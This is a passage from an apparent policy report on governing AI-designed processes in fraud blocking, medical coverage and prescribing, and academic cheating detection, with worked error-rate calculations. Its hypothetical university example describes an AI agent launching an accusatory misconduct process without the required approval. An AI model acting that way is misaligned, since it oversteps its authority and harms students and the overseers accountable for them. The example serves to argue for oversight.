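The second version lets through 20 more frauds a day, worth £9,000, but spares 280 customers from having a payment wrongly blocked, which is about £32 of fraud for each customer spared. No formula can settle whether this is worthwhile, so the owner has to defend it in her own words. She writes that blocking a deposit can do damage the bank cannot repair, and that she will withdraw the rule if it wrongly blocks more than 160 payments in a day.

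Reviewers check each blocked payment and release the legitimate ones. At six minutes each, 700 payments take 70 hours, so the bank needs 12 people reviewing for six hours a day, plus cover. It starts with a random 10% of customers, which needs only two reviewers, and extends blocking to more customers only when it has trained the other reviewers. It measures how many fraudulent and how many legitimate payments the reviewers release. If they released 2% of the 580 frauds, thieves would take about £5,000 a day.

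The audit record contains both versions, their test results and the owner's rejection of the first. For each blocked payment, it lists the rule version, the time and the reviewer's decision.

A customer whose payment the rule blocks gets a message at once:

> We have stopped your payment of £450 to a new payee because we suspect fraud. If you want to make this payment, call us on the number on your card. A member of staff who can release it will answer within 30 minutes.

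The bank leaves the one-hour condition out of the message and discloses it only to its regulator, in the full change notice, along with the 120 legitimate payments it expects to stop each day. UK payment law generally requires a bank to tell a customer that it has refused a payment and, where possible, why. US rules requiring lenders to send adverse action notices would generally not apply, because blocking a payment is not refusing credit.

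Outside auditors examine the process within six months of full use. They randomly sample 299 blocked payments and another 299 cases from tenants' deposits, the group most at risk. Frauds the rule missed are not among the blocked payments, so the auditors also trace a sample of the frauds that customers reported and check whether the exemption for established payees let them through.

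## Healthcare: current rules and a treatment-approval example

US regulators examine diagnostic software much more closely than software that schedules appointments or decides whether an insurer pays. An AI agent that redesigns either process can therefore change thousands of people's treatment without review by a device regulator.

### Where device regulation stops

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One is *clinical decision support*, software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must advise a health professional.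 The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The 2022 version generally treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. Software that estimates long-term heart risk from blood pressure and smoking history can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is still regulated as a device, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

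The change relies more on the professional's own check, but the experiments with radiologists and other doctors described earlier suggest that this check often fails when the software is wrong.

The Cures Act also exempts administrative software, including software for appointment schedules, billing, insurance claims and benefit eligibility decisions. The table shows which side of the boundary each of five AI-designed processes would probably fall on.

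| Process | Effect on care | FDA device review? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the front of the queue | Some patients get treatment sooner | Yes |
| Suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows the reasons | The doctor may change the prescription | Usually not, if it meets the four conditions |
| Sorts referral letters by urgency | Some patients see a specialist weeks later | Depends on whether it makes a clinical judgement and who checks it |
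| Double-books patients who are likely to miss appointments | Those who do attend wait longer, and some leave | No |
| Refuses to pay for a scan until the patient has tried physiotherapy | A diagnosis may come too late | No |

The harm from an administrative process can be large. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software ranked patients by predicted costs. Because hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it ranked Black patients as needing less help. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

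Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, along with those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A private insurer's process for approving treatment is not clearly on the list.

### The disclosure rule for health records

Most US hospitals keep patients' records in federally certified software. A rule known as HTI-1 gave developers of this software until the end of 2024 to start giving users information about the predictive tools they supply with it. The rule lists 31 items, called *source attributes*. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they include the tool's intended use, the uses it is unsuitable for and descriptions of its training and test data, and users must be able to read them in plain language. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these attributes to a nutrition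 label.

The federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC) now wants to repeal this requirement. Its HTI-5 proposal would "fully remove" what it calls AI model cards, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026, so the requirement was still in force then. It could end quickly, because the change would take effect as soon as a final rule does, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*.

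The office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A doctor seeing a patient is unlikely to read 31 items, but they are more useful to the hospital's accountable owner, who must decide whether the tool suits the hospital's patients. A hospital can write the same list into its contracts whatever happens to the rule. The list describes only the tool, so the owner also has to record how the hospital uses it, such as the score at which a nurse gets an alert.

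### Refusals by insurers

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed refusals for the mismatches in batches. According to a company document cited by ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software that sped up payment, and that it did not deny anyone care because it ran after treatment. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead without deciding whether their allegations were true.

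The case against UnitedHealth concerns care that patients had not yet received. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died alleged that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict to cut nursing home stays short. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families claimed that its error rate was above 90%, based on the share of refusals reversed on appeal, and said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, again without deciding the facts.

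A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the increase.

Both insurers say doctors made the decisions, and the law mostly requires only that. Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the federal insurance for older people, must have a physician or another suitable health professional review any refusal on medical grounds. In February 2024 the federal Medicare agency told these plans that they may use an algorithm to assist but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency later proposed specific safeguards for AI but left them out of its final rule of April 2025.

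California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision, and the AI tool must consider the patient's own history, not only group data. Texas and Arizona have passed similar laws. Such state laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly, and those employers cover most American workers with job-based insurance.

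None of these laws sets a minimum time for review or requires an insurer to measure how many errors its clinicians catch. A doctor signed each of Cigna's refusals, so a rule that only required a doctor's signature would not have prevented them. California's requirement to consider the patient's own history is stronger, because a doctor cannot do that in 1.2 seconds.

### Utah widens an AI's authority in stages

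Utah is testing whether an AI can take over a decision that the law reserves for clinicians. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service. A 2024 law lets the state suspend enforcement of particular rules while a company tests a product. The state and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, which can be extended once. The published text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

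The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the medicine is on a list of about 190. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the bottle or label, searches a pharmacy database for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It must pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any point. The company must log every decision point and report to the state monthly.

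In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, including one in which Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the conditions of the Nolla pilot, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports the patient numbers.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
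|---|---|---|
| Physicians check every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians check every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians check a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Result needed to move on | Measures listed, but no pass marks | 95% agreement with physicians, and no missed "hard stop" |

A hard stop is a reason the patient must not have the drug. Nolla's conditions are better because they fix the pass marks in advance, though 100 patients is a small test. If ten of them had a hard stop and the AI caught all ten, it might still miss as many as 26% of hard stops in the long run.

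Doctronic's 250 patients are few for a list of medicines that runs from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban, as they would average fewer than two per medicine. Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter version, with 250 reviews in each drug class. The second phase is also uncertain, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described it as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to check every case. The state may amend the plan in writing, and it should publish any changes.

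The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running the service and for covering claims against the state offices involved. Injured patients keep their right to sue. But the licensing division agrees not to discipline the company for prescribing without a licence, or a clinician who is involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber. This spares clinicians from taking the blame for a system they had little control over, but it also means that the named prescriber may never have considered the prescription. The company should also name the person who approved the process.

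#### Results so far

In the first five months, when physicians still approved every renewal, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctronic's better-known figure of 97% counts a case as agreement if either the first or a second physician approved. The second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the rate. In a fair test, the second physician would also review some cases that the first had approved. All the physicians worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

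Physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would change the process and should require new tests.

After about three months, the state had no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites later figures that journalists obtained from the state: patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. By the 3/*n* rule, even 600 renewals without serious harm would be compatible with a serious-harm rate of 1 in 200. As long as physicians approve every renewal, the record reflects their work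 as well as the AI's.

#### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. On medical grounds, it argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

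The state refused the next day. It replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal and that it could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board objected mainly to the later ones. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the right comparison may be a hurried human renewal. Utah could settle this by having independent physicians assess a random sample of ordinary renewals alongside the AI's.

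In response to the criticism, the state removed two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board. In May its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which could reduce the AI's dependence on what patients remember. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

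It is unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but Utah cannot waive federal law. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had approached the FDA. The decision-support exemption covers advice to health professionals, and the FDA still applies its device policies to software for patients. Doctronic's system would be hard to fit within that exemption because it deals directly with patients and issues most renewals before any physician sees them.

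### Why 64 successful appeals show so little

A hypothetical US insurer receives 10,000 requests a month for scans and operations on backs, hips and knees. It pays for many of these only if the patient has tried physiotherapy first. Staff used to phone the patient's doctor when they could not tell whether this had happened. An AI agent designs a faster process that instead searches the insurer's payment records for physiotherapy. In its first month, the new process refuses 800 requests. Eighty patients appeal, and 64 win.

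The insurer might report 64 errors in 10,000 requests, or 0.64%. The patients' lawyers might claim that the route is wrong 80% of the time. Both would be guessing about the 720 patients who did not appeal. Assuming that the appeals reached the right answers, the total depends almost entirely on those patients:

| Share of the 720 wrongly refused | Wrong refusals in total | Share of all 800 refusals |
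|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 8% |
| 5% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 25% | 244 | 30.5% |
| 80% | 640 | 80% |
| 100% | 784 | 98% |

People who appeal may have stronger cases, or a doctor with time to write letters. Others may give up because they are in too much pain or don't know they can appeal. The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth case has the same weakness. Real appeal rates are also low. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals.

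The insurer can find out about the 720 by reviewing a random sample of them:

1. Software draws 120 of the 720 at random and mixes them with 120 approved requests.
2. Two clinicians who do not work on the route assess each file separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the outcome.
3. They phone the patient's doctor if anything is missing.
4. A third clinician settles disagreements.
5. The insurer immediately approves any request that it should not have refused.

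Suppose the clinicians find that 30 of the 120 refusals were wrong. The estimate is then

wrong refusals = 64 + 720 × (30 ÷ 120) = 244.

The 95% interval runs from about 193 to 295, so the insurer can estimate that roughly a quarter to a third of its refusals were wrong. Two clinicians each spend half an hour per file, so reviewing the 240 files takes 240 clinician-hours. The approved half of the sample also shows whether the route is approving unnecessary operations.

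The sample also shows the cause. Of the 30 patients wrongly refused, 27 had joined the insurer within the past year. They had done their physiotherapy under a previous insurer, so the new one had no record of paying for it. Staff can now start by checking the other recent members among the 720.

*Each month, the insurer reviews a random sample of the refusals that nobody has contested. It publishes its estimate of all wrong refusals beside the number of successful appeals.*

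Federal rules already require many insurers to publish how many requests they refuse and how many they approve after an appeal, but those figures alone would not have revealed this fault.

### From design to compensation

A physician in charge of approvals should be responsible for the route, which should have a limit on wrong refusals as well as a budget. The route scores 2 points each for people affected, novelty and access, and 3 each for severity and reversibility. Because the total is 12, it needs her approval before launch.

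Independent testers should include an invented patient who changed insurers last month. If they miss this case, a shadow run will probably expose the fault. In one week's 2,500 requests, the new route would refuse 200 and the old one, say, 140. At least 60 requests would therefore get different decisions, and staff could read 60 such files in 30 hours. The owner would send the route back to the agent, which might restore the phone call for anyone who joined within the past year. The insurer would then use the corrected route for a random 5% of requests.

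The route can approve requests by itself, but a clinician decides every refusal. At 20 minutes each, 800 refusals a month take about 267 hours, which is work for three clinicians. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would take 27 clinicians. More review time alone would not have helped with this fault, because the file of a patient who had changed insurers looked complete. A clinician could have met California's requirements and still upheld the refusal. Clinicians need to see how far back the insurer's records go, and the planted errors used to test them should include a file like this.

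The audit record therefore stores, for every refusal, the version of the route, the records it searched and the dates they cover. The same details make a useful letter possible:

> We have not approved your back operation because we found no record of physiotherapy. Our records begin on 1 June, when you joined us. If you had physiotherapy before then, you or your doctor can tell us by phone, and a clinician will decide again within two working days. If you have new numbness between your legs or trouble passing urine, go to an emergency department now; you do not need our approval to do so.

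The insurer sends its regulator the full change notice, including the number of extra refusals it expects.

Appeals arrive too late to serve as a stop rule. The insurer should instead compare refusal rates each week for groups such as recent members, and stop the route if one group's rate passes a limit. Speed matters more here than it did for the bank's blocked payments, because patients go on waiting until someone finds the error. If *w* patients a month are wrongly refused and do not appeal, and the fault lasts *t* months, then

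months of delayed treatment = *w* × *t*² ÷ 2.

With 180 such patients a month, a fault that lasts one month causes 90 patient-months of delay, while one that lasts three months causes 810, nine times as much.

Rollback restores the phone calls and lets staff reconsider the refused requests, starting with patients whose symptoms are getting worse. The insurer can also repay those who paid for the operation themselves. Neither step can repair a nerve permanently damaged during the wait, or restore the wages of someone who lost her job because she could not stand. The insurer should contact these patients to offer compensation rather than wait for claims, since many may still believe the refusal was correct.

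The outside auditors treat recent members as the group at risk and repeat part of the insurer's monthly re-review to check its estimate. They should also phone some of the patients who never requested treatment again after a refusal, because those who gave up on treatment have no further entries in the insurer's records.

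## Education: current rules and a suspected-cheating example

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists four uses of AI in education as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, give examples for each use of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

| High-risk use | Example that counts | Similar process that does not |
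|---|---|---|
| Admission and allocation | Scores university applications, or decides who is eligible for a scholarship | Answers applicants' questions about entry requirements |
| Assessing learning | Proposes essay marks that count towards a final grade | Gives feedback on practice exercises |
| Choosing a level | Places new pupils in beginner or advanced classes | Suggests courses to a student who wants ideas |
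| Monitoring tests | Watches for cheating during an online exam | Checks submitted essays for plagiarism |

The list is exhaustive, so an AI agent can redesign any other process, such as timetabling, without triggering the high-risk duties. If an agent moves chemistry to the same hour as advanced maths, no pupil can take both, and some will be unable to apply for degrees that require them. It is less clear whether referrals to student support are high-risk. The draft excludes software that tracks students' engagement and reports it to teachers, so a process that alerts a tutor when a student stops logging in would probably not be high-risk, but one that recommends how much support a pupil with special educational needs should get would be high-risk.

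A university cannot avoid the duties just by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It also cannot avoid them by splitting a high-risk task between several agents, because the draft treats linked components with a joint purpose as one system.

The draft looks too generous in exempting an AI system that a human invigilator asks to confirm a suspicion of cheating, on the grounds that the AI is improving a human task that is already complete. An invigilator who asks is probably still undecided, and automation bias makes it likely that the AI's report will determine the outcome.

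### What the UK and US authorities require

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has the firmest rule. Ofqual (2024) confirmed that awarding organisations, which grant school and vocational qualifications, may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. Its binding regulations require these organisations to use human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* extends the ban to marking by the schools and colleges that teach its courses. Using AI as the only remote invigilator is also "unlikely to be compliant".

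Ofqual (2026) considered AI promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. It updated its policy in July without changing its approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The word "only" leaves a gap in the rule, because an examiner who accepts 200 AI marks an hour takes part in the marking but hardly exercises judgement. The rule also does not clearly cover an AI agent that changes which exam papers get a second marker. Universities set their own marking rules, because Ofqual does not regulate degrees.

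The e-Assessment Association (eAA), whose members include technology providers, wants faster adoption. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of responses and passed uncertain ones to people. The association is right that human markers are inconsistent too, but the 91% figure does not show how far off the other marks were, or how often two examiners would have agreed. Appeals are another obstacle. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator told MPs appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker.

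The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges, including for filtering, privacy and manipulation. The standards are guidance rather than law and are mainly for suppliers, although the department tells schools in its staff training materials to always follow them. Data protection law and schools' legal duties to keep children safe apply regardless.

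The US Department of Education mostly uses grants to influence schools. Its *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) lets the Secretary favour AI projects when awarding some federal grants. Bailey (2026) points out in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that this is not a regulation or a mandate. In a July 2025 letter, the department confirmed that schools may spend federal grants on AI if they obey existing law. According to K-12 Dive, the letter also set out principles, including that educators should lead the use of AI. These principles are not binding, but schools must still follow privacy and disability laws. In February 2026 the Illinois State Board of Education reminded school districts, in its *Letter to Administrators Artificial Intelligence and Individualized Education Programs* (2026), of their legal responsibilities for the education plans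 of pupils with disabilities.

### Two formulas that failed

In 2020 the UK government cancelled England's exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual used a statistical formula to award A-level grades, which decide most school-leavers' university places. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, the formula did not use the predictions. It took the school's results from up to three previous years, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the grades in rank order. If the adjusted results implied one failure in a class of 20, the lowest-ranked student failed, however good her work was. Students in very small groups, which were more common in private schools, received the grades their teachers had predicted.

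When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages the same day, but the main problem was the method itself, which publication did not fix. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results might have no top grade available to her, whether or not she understood the formula. Publication also came too late for anyone to object before universities acted on the grades. On 15 August Ofqual issued rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours.

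After protests, Ofqual and the government abandoned the formula on 17 August and gave each student the higher of the teacher's predicted grade and the formula's grade. The share of A-level entries in England with an A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019. Ofqual had used a formula partly because it expected teachers' predictions to be generous, so it knew that falling back on them was likely to inflate grades. Some students had already lost their university places, and universities had to take many more students than planned.

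The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The software company SAS produced the scores. The main problem was that SAS kept its formula and code secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores or check them for errors. The district did not check them either, and it would not promptly correct a known error because that meant rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores.

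In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them a fair procedure. He found that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He reasoned that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that a public employer could not then dismiss people based on secret scores. The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. The case settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

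Both processes used fixed formulas that people had chosen. An AI agent that revised its formula every month would make it even harder for a student or teacher to check a result.

### Small institutions, children and vendors

Most schools and colleges are too small to test an AI process properly. Suppose a college receives 500 essays a term, 475 of them honest, and its software wrongly flags five of the honest ones. The estimated error rate is about 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.4%. If 20 such colleges pooled their results and found 95 errors in 9,500 honest essays, the interval would narrow to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Few colleges employ anyone who could do this analysis, and few auditors specialise in education.

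Many of the people affected are children. A 12-year-old may not realise that she can contest a decision to put her in a lower set, and that decision may limit which exams she can take four years later. Schools should therefore notify parents as well as pupils, and review serious decisions without waiting for complaints. Under a recital to the EU's GDPR, solely automated decisions with serious effects should not be made about children, though recitals are not binding by themselves.

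Schools also depend heavily on vendors, which can add an AI feature to a platform already in use and so change a process that nobody at the school has reviewed. Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026) records a parliamentary question about whether schools and parents are told about such features in Google Workspace for Education, and have to consent, before young pupils get them. In reply, the minister referred to the department's product standards.

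Three arrangements could make up for what small institutions lack.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared audit | Enough cases to measure errors, at a cost each school can afford | May miss how one school uses the product |
| Central approval of products | One expert test serves thousands of schools | A mistake reaches all of them, and updates soon make the test out of date |
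| Vendor duties | The vendor knows the product and can correct it | The vendor has a reason to report favourable results |

Central approval is most useful for products that affect admission or final grades, where a school's own mistake would be hard to reverse. Approving every classroom tool would take too long. Central approval also covers only the product, not how schools use it. Two schools could use the same approved software, one to offer pupils extra lessons and the other to exclude them from a course.

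The Department for Education's standards rely on duties placed on vendors. Some standards apply to companies further up the supply chain, such as the maker of the underlying model, but the supplier that deals with the school must make sure they are met. This is sensible because a primary school cannot question a model's developer directly. But without an outside check, such as a shared audit, the school has only the supplier's word. Colleges can also use the ring described earlier to examine how each of them uses the product. Central bodies can save schools work by drafting policies, as the California Department of Education did in *Release of Model Policy* (2026), but each school still has to test its own process.

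*Schools that use the same AI product share an audit of it. Each school can switch off any AI feature that the audit has not covered, and does so before using the product for serious decisions.*

### An essay check that accuses 95 honest students

A hypothetical English university receives 10,000 essays a term, each from a different student. A manager asks the university's AI agent to reduce the time staff spend looking for cheating. On Monday the agent launches a process that scores every essay for signs of copying or undisclosed AI writing. The process refers students with high scores to the misconduct office, withholds their marks and sends them an email saying they have "breached academic rules".

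Suppose 5% of the essays break the rules. The process catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

rule-breakers referred = 10,000 × 5% × 80% = 400

honest students referred = 10,000 × 95% × 1% = 95.

So 95 of the 495 students it refers, or 19%, did nothing wrong. It also misses 100 rule-breakers. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software clears 99% of honest essays, and a busy lecturer might conclude that only 1% of the accused are innocent. The real share depends on how common cheating is:

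| Essays that break the rules | Rule-breakers referred | Honest students referred | Innocent share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 10% |

On Wednesday a clerk in the misconduct office notices the emails and pauses the process. The university releases the marks, withdraws the accusations and apologises to everyone who received one. It also removes the agent's permission to send emails or withhold marks.

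The head of academic standards becomes the accountable owner. On the scoring scale, the process gets 2 points each for people affected and reversibility, and 3 each for severity, novelty and access. Penalties for cheating can include losing a whole qualification, according to Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026), and an overseas student expelled from a university may lose the right to stay in the country. With 13 points, the process should have needed the owner's approval, so the incident report has to explain why the university's software let the agent launch it.

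At an EU university, this process would probably fall outside the high-risk class, because the Commission's draft excludes checks on essays that students write unsupervised. If the agent also lowered the marks of essays it flagged, it would be helping to decide final grades, and the whole system would probably be high-risk.

### Testing without knowing who cheated

The university cannot measure the error rate from past cases because it does not know which students were innocent. Independent testers can instead use essays from before 2022, when students had no access to modern chatbots. These could still contain copied passages, so the testers read every essay that the software flags. They also ask volunteers to write 200 essays that break the rules. The volunteers may cheat less skilfully than real offenders, so the measured catch rate is probably a little high.

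The testers need to check the results separately for students who write in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of the 91 essays they tested by non-native English speakers. Newer detectors may do better, but the university cannot assume so. Its testers run the agent's process on 1,000 old essays from each group and find 30 false flags among second-language writers and five among the others. If second-language writers wrote a fifth of the honest essays, they would account for 57 of the 95 mistaken referrals.

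The owner rejects the process. The agent's revised version ignores predictable wording, which caused most of these errors, and requires a higher score before it refers anyone. In new tests, it wrongly flags 0.2% of essays in each group.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers referred | 400 | 300 |
| Honest students referred | 95 | 19 |
| Innocent share of referrals | 19% | 6% |
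| Staff time for a first reading, at 30 minutes each | 248 hours | 160 hours |

The revised version misses 100 more rule-breakers, but 76 fewer honest students are accused. The owner accepts this trade-off because other checks may still catch cheating, while a wrong finding can affect an honest student for years. Some lecturers will reasonably object that undetected cheating is unfair to honest students. The university could respond by setting more supervised assessments, which deter cheating without accusing anyone.

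A shadow run can last a whole term because the old checks continue alongside it. The university should not open cases based on its results, because nobody told those students about the new process. After the shadow run, the university applies the process to a random tenth of courses.

### A hearing before any penalty

Universities commonly decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning a panel must think it more likely than not that the student broke the rules. This standard is dangerous when software selects the cases. Every student before the panel has a high score, so the score does little to separate the innocent from the guilty. With the revised version, 94% of referred students are guilty, so a panel could reason that each one probably cheated and punish all 319, including the 19 who did not. More accurate software makes this reasoning more tempting.

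Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) similarly advises awarding organisations to treat detection tools' results as evidence, but not as the sole basis for a finding. The advice creates no new requirements, though the underlying duty to take all reasonable steps to prevent malpractice is binding.

*The university imposes no penalty and withholds no mark until a panel has heard the student. The panel does not see the AI's score, and it needs other evidence to find that the student broke the rules.*

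A lecturer first reads each essay without seeing the score and closes the case if nothing else suggests misconduct. If lecturers close a quarter of the 319 cases, about 240 hearings remain. Two panel members spend an hour on each, so the hearings take about 480 hours a term. The university must have that time available before launch.

At the hearing, the panel can compare the essay with its sources, look at drafts and ask the student to explain the argument. An honest student may be nervous or have kept no drafts, so neither proves cheating. The student can bring an adviser and receives written reasons for the decision, which they can appeal to people who had no part in it. A school pupil should also have a parent present.

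The university can test the first readings by planting old essays known to be honest, but it should not stage a hearing with a real student. If lecturers clear only 75% of the planted essays, a quarter of the innocent students would still face a hearing.

The first message should make clear that nobody has decided anything:

> We would like to talk to you about the history essay you submitted on 10 March. Software selected it for a check, and a lecturer then found two passages that closely match a published article. We enclose both. We have not decided that you broke any rules. In tests, about one in 17 of the essays the software selected was honest. We will mark your essay as usual. Please meet us on 14 April and bring any notes or drafts you have. You may bring an adviser, and the students' union can provide one free of charge.

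### Notice, records and putting mistakes right

The university publishes its change notice before the term begins, so students know about the check before they write their essays. The published version includes the error rates for both groups but omits the score that triggers a referral, because students who knew it could edit a copied essay until it passed. The university sends the full notice to the Office for Students, which regulates English universities.

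For each referral, the audit record stores the essay, the software version, the score, the evidence the panel saw and the reasons for its decision. Access to the scores should be restricted, because a lecturer marking the student's next essay might otherwise see that the student was once suspected.

The process needs a stop rule that works before hearings finish. After every vendor update, the university can rerun the 2,000 old essays, of which the revised version should wrongly flag about four. If it flags more than ten, which would happen by chance only about once in 350 updates, the process stops and lecturers return to their previous checks.

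If the university withdraws the process, it reviews every finding that began with a referral. It corrects the students' records, informs any employer or professional body that received the wrong result, and compensates students who lost a job or had to repeat a year.

With only 319 referrals a term, outside auditors can read all of them rather than a sample. They should also interview students who admitted misconduct before any hearing took place, because an innocent student might accept a small penalty rather than risk expulsion. In the Horizon scandal, some sub-postmasters similarly pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft.
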